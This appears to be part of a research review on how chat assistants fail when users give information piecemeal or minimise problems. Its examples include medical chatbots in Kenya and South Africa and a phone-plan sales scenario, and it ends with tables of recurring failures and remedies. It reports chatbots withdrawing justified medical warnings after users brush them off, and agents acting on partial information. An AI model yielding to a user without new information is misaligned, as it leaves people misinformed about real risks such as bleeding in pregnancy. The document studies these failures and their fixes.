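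At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept its warning in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which the user minimised a symptom. The failure appeared with general models (ChatGPT and Claude) and even with MedGemma, a model trained on medical material.

This differs from ordinary low effort because the user wants a particular answer. The reasons still often involve effort, such as a hospital that is far away, a partner who is at work, or a trip that might be wasted. In the phone-plan case, the equivalent is a customer who hears that Basic doesn't work abroad and types "it'll be fine".

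The software around the model caused some failures. It closed the session when the user wrote "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "OK"), even if a medical concern was unresolved. In one test, the chatbot referred a user to a clinician, which ended the session and returned her to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person. Tests with only talkative simulated users might never trigger the first fault, because low-effort users are the ones who send one-word acknowledgements.

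After Mittal and colleagues changed both the prompts and the software, the Kenyan chatbot kept its warning in every such scenario. They don't claim that their scores before and after are strictly comparable, because they added scenarios between rounds and memory carried over from one simulated user to the next affected some early results. The South African chatbot improved only partly. In a scenario with a child who might have had meningitis, it refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon. Two of the researchers also work for UserTrace, the company behind the test framework.

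### Failures that recur

The same mistakes appear in tests with very different tasks and users.

| Failure | Clearest evidence | In the phone-plan chat |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing too early | Laban and colleagues' comparison of early and late answers | Recommends Annual after the first message |
| Acting on partial information | Bao and colleagues' agents with risky tools | Signs the customer up before travel comes up |
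| Asking again without learning more | Qwen 3.5 Flash with Ta and colleagues' vague user | Sends a third question about data after "idk" |
| Using details the user has dropped | Chen and colleagues' rejected changes | Keeps comparing prices with a plan the customer refused |
| Yielding without new information | Mittal and colleagues' withdrawn warnings | Forgets roaming after "it'll be fine" |

Training an assistant simply to defer more to the user could make it less likely to hold on to early guesses about things the user never said, but more likely to give up claims it had good reason to make. The assistant needs to keep track of what the user has stated, what it has assumed and what it knows independently. It could then drop its guess about the customer's travel and still insist that Basic has no roaming.

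### What the remedies gain and what they cost

Most of the remedies that researchers have measured help only partly.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's instructions mention that details may arrive late | About 1% better on split tasks | None |
| The model writes with no deliberate randomness | Unreliability on split tasks still about 30 points | None |
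| Each message repeats every earlier requirement | 15–20% better on split tasks | None if software does it |
| The user starts again with everything in one message | About 95% of the score with the original instruction | Collecting the facts and resending them |
| Developers train the model to answer a split task as it would the complete one | 40.3% to 51.1% on average for four smaller models | None |
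| The agent may ask questions | 9 to 19 points better on operating-system and database tasks, worse with outside services | About half to one extra exchange in successful conversations |
| A prompt explains how to clarify | Reward up by 0.01–0.02 with cooperative users | Slightly fewer questions |
| Rules and software changes protect a medical warning | From 2 of 9 scenarios to all of them | Repeated warnings, and perhaps some needless trips |

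Starting a new chat works best of the general remedies, but the user has to do it. Few low-effort users would, since the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed mostly retried with as little effort as possible. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to collect the requirements for the new chat, which takes one short message. The user must still realise that something has gone wrong, and the phone customer who typed "ok" to Basic hasn't realised this.

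Training requires nothing from the user, but the trained models still failed about half the time. Chen and colleagues' method trains a model on the conversation, with the target supplied by an unchanged copy that sees the complete task. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning when the user had rejected a change (38.6% compared with 39.1%).

Counting the scenarios in which the chatbot stood by its medical warnings can't show whether the fix went too far, because a chatbot that never softened any warning would also pass. Mittal and colleagues did check other conversations, in South Africa, for false alarms. In the Kenyan bleeding scenario, the repaired chatbot repeated its advice to go to hospital through six objections. That persistence is right for bleeding in pregnancy but would frustrate a phone company's customers.

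The gains in the table don't account for users who leave because of an extra question. Suppose an assistant finds the right plan for 60% of phone customers without asking about travel, and for 75% of those who stay to answer that question. If customers who leave count as failures and a share q leave when asked, asking raises the success rate only if 0.75 × (1 − q) > 0.60, so fewer than one in five can leave.
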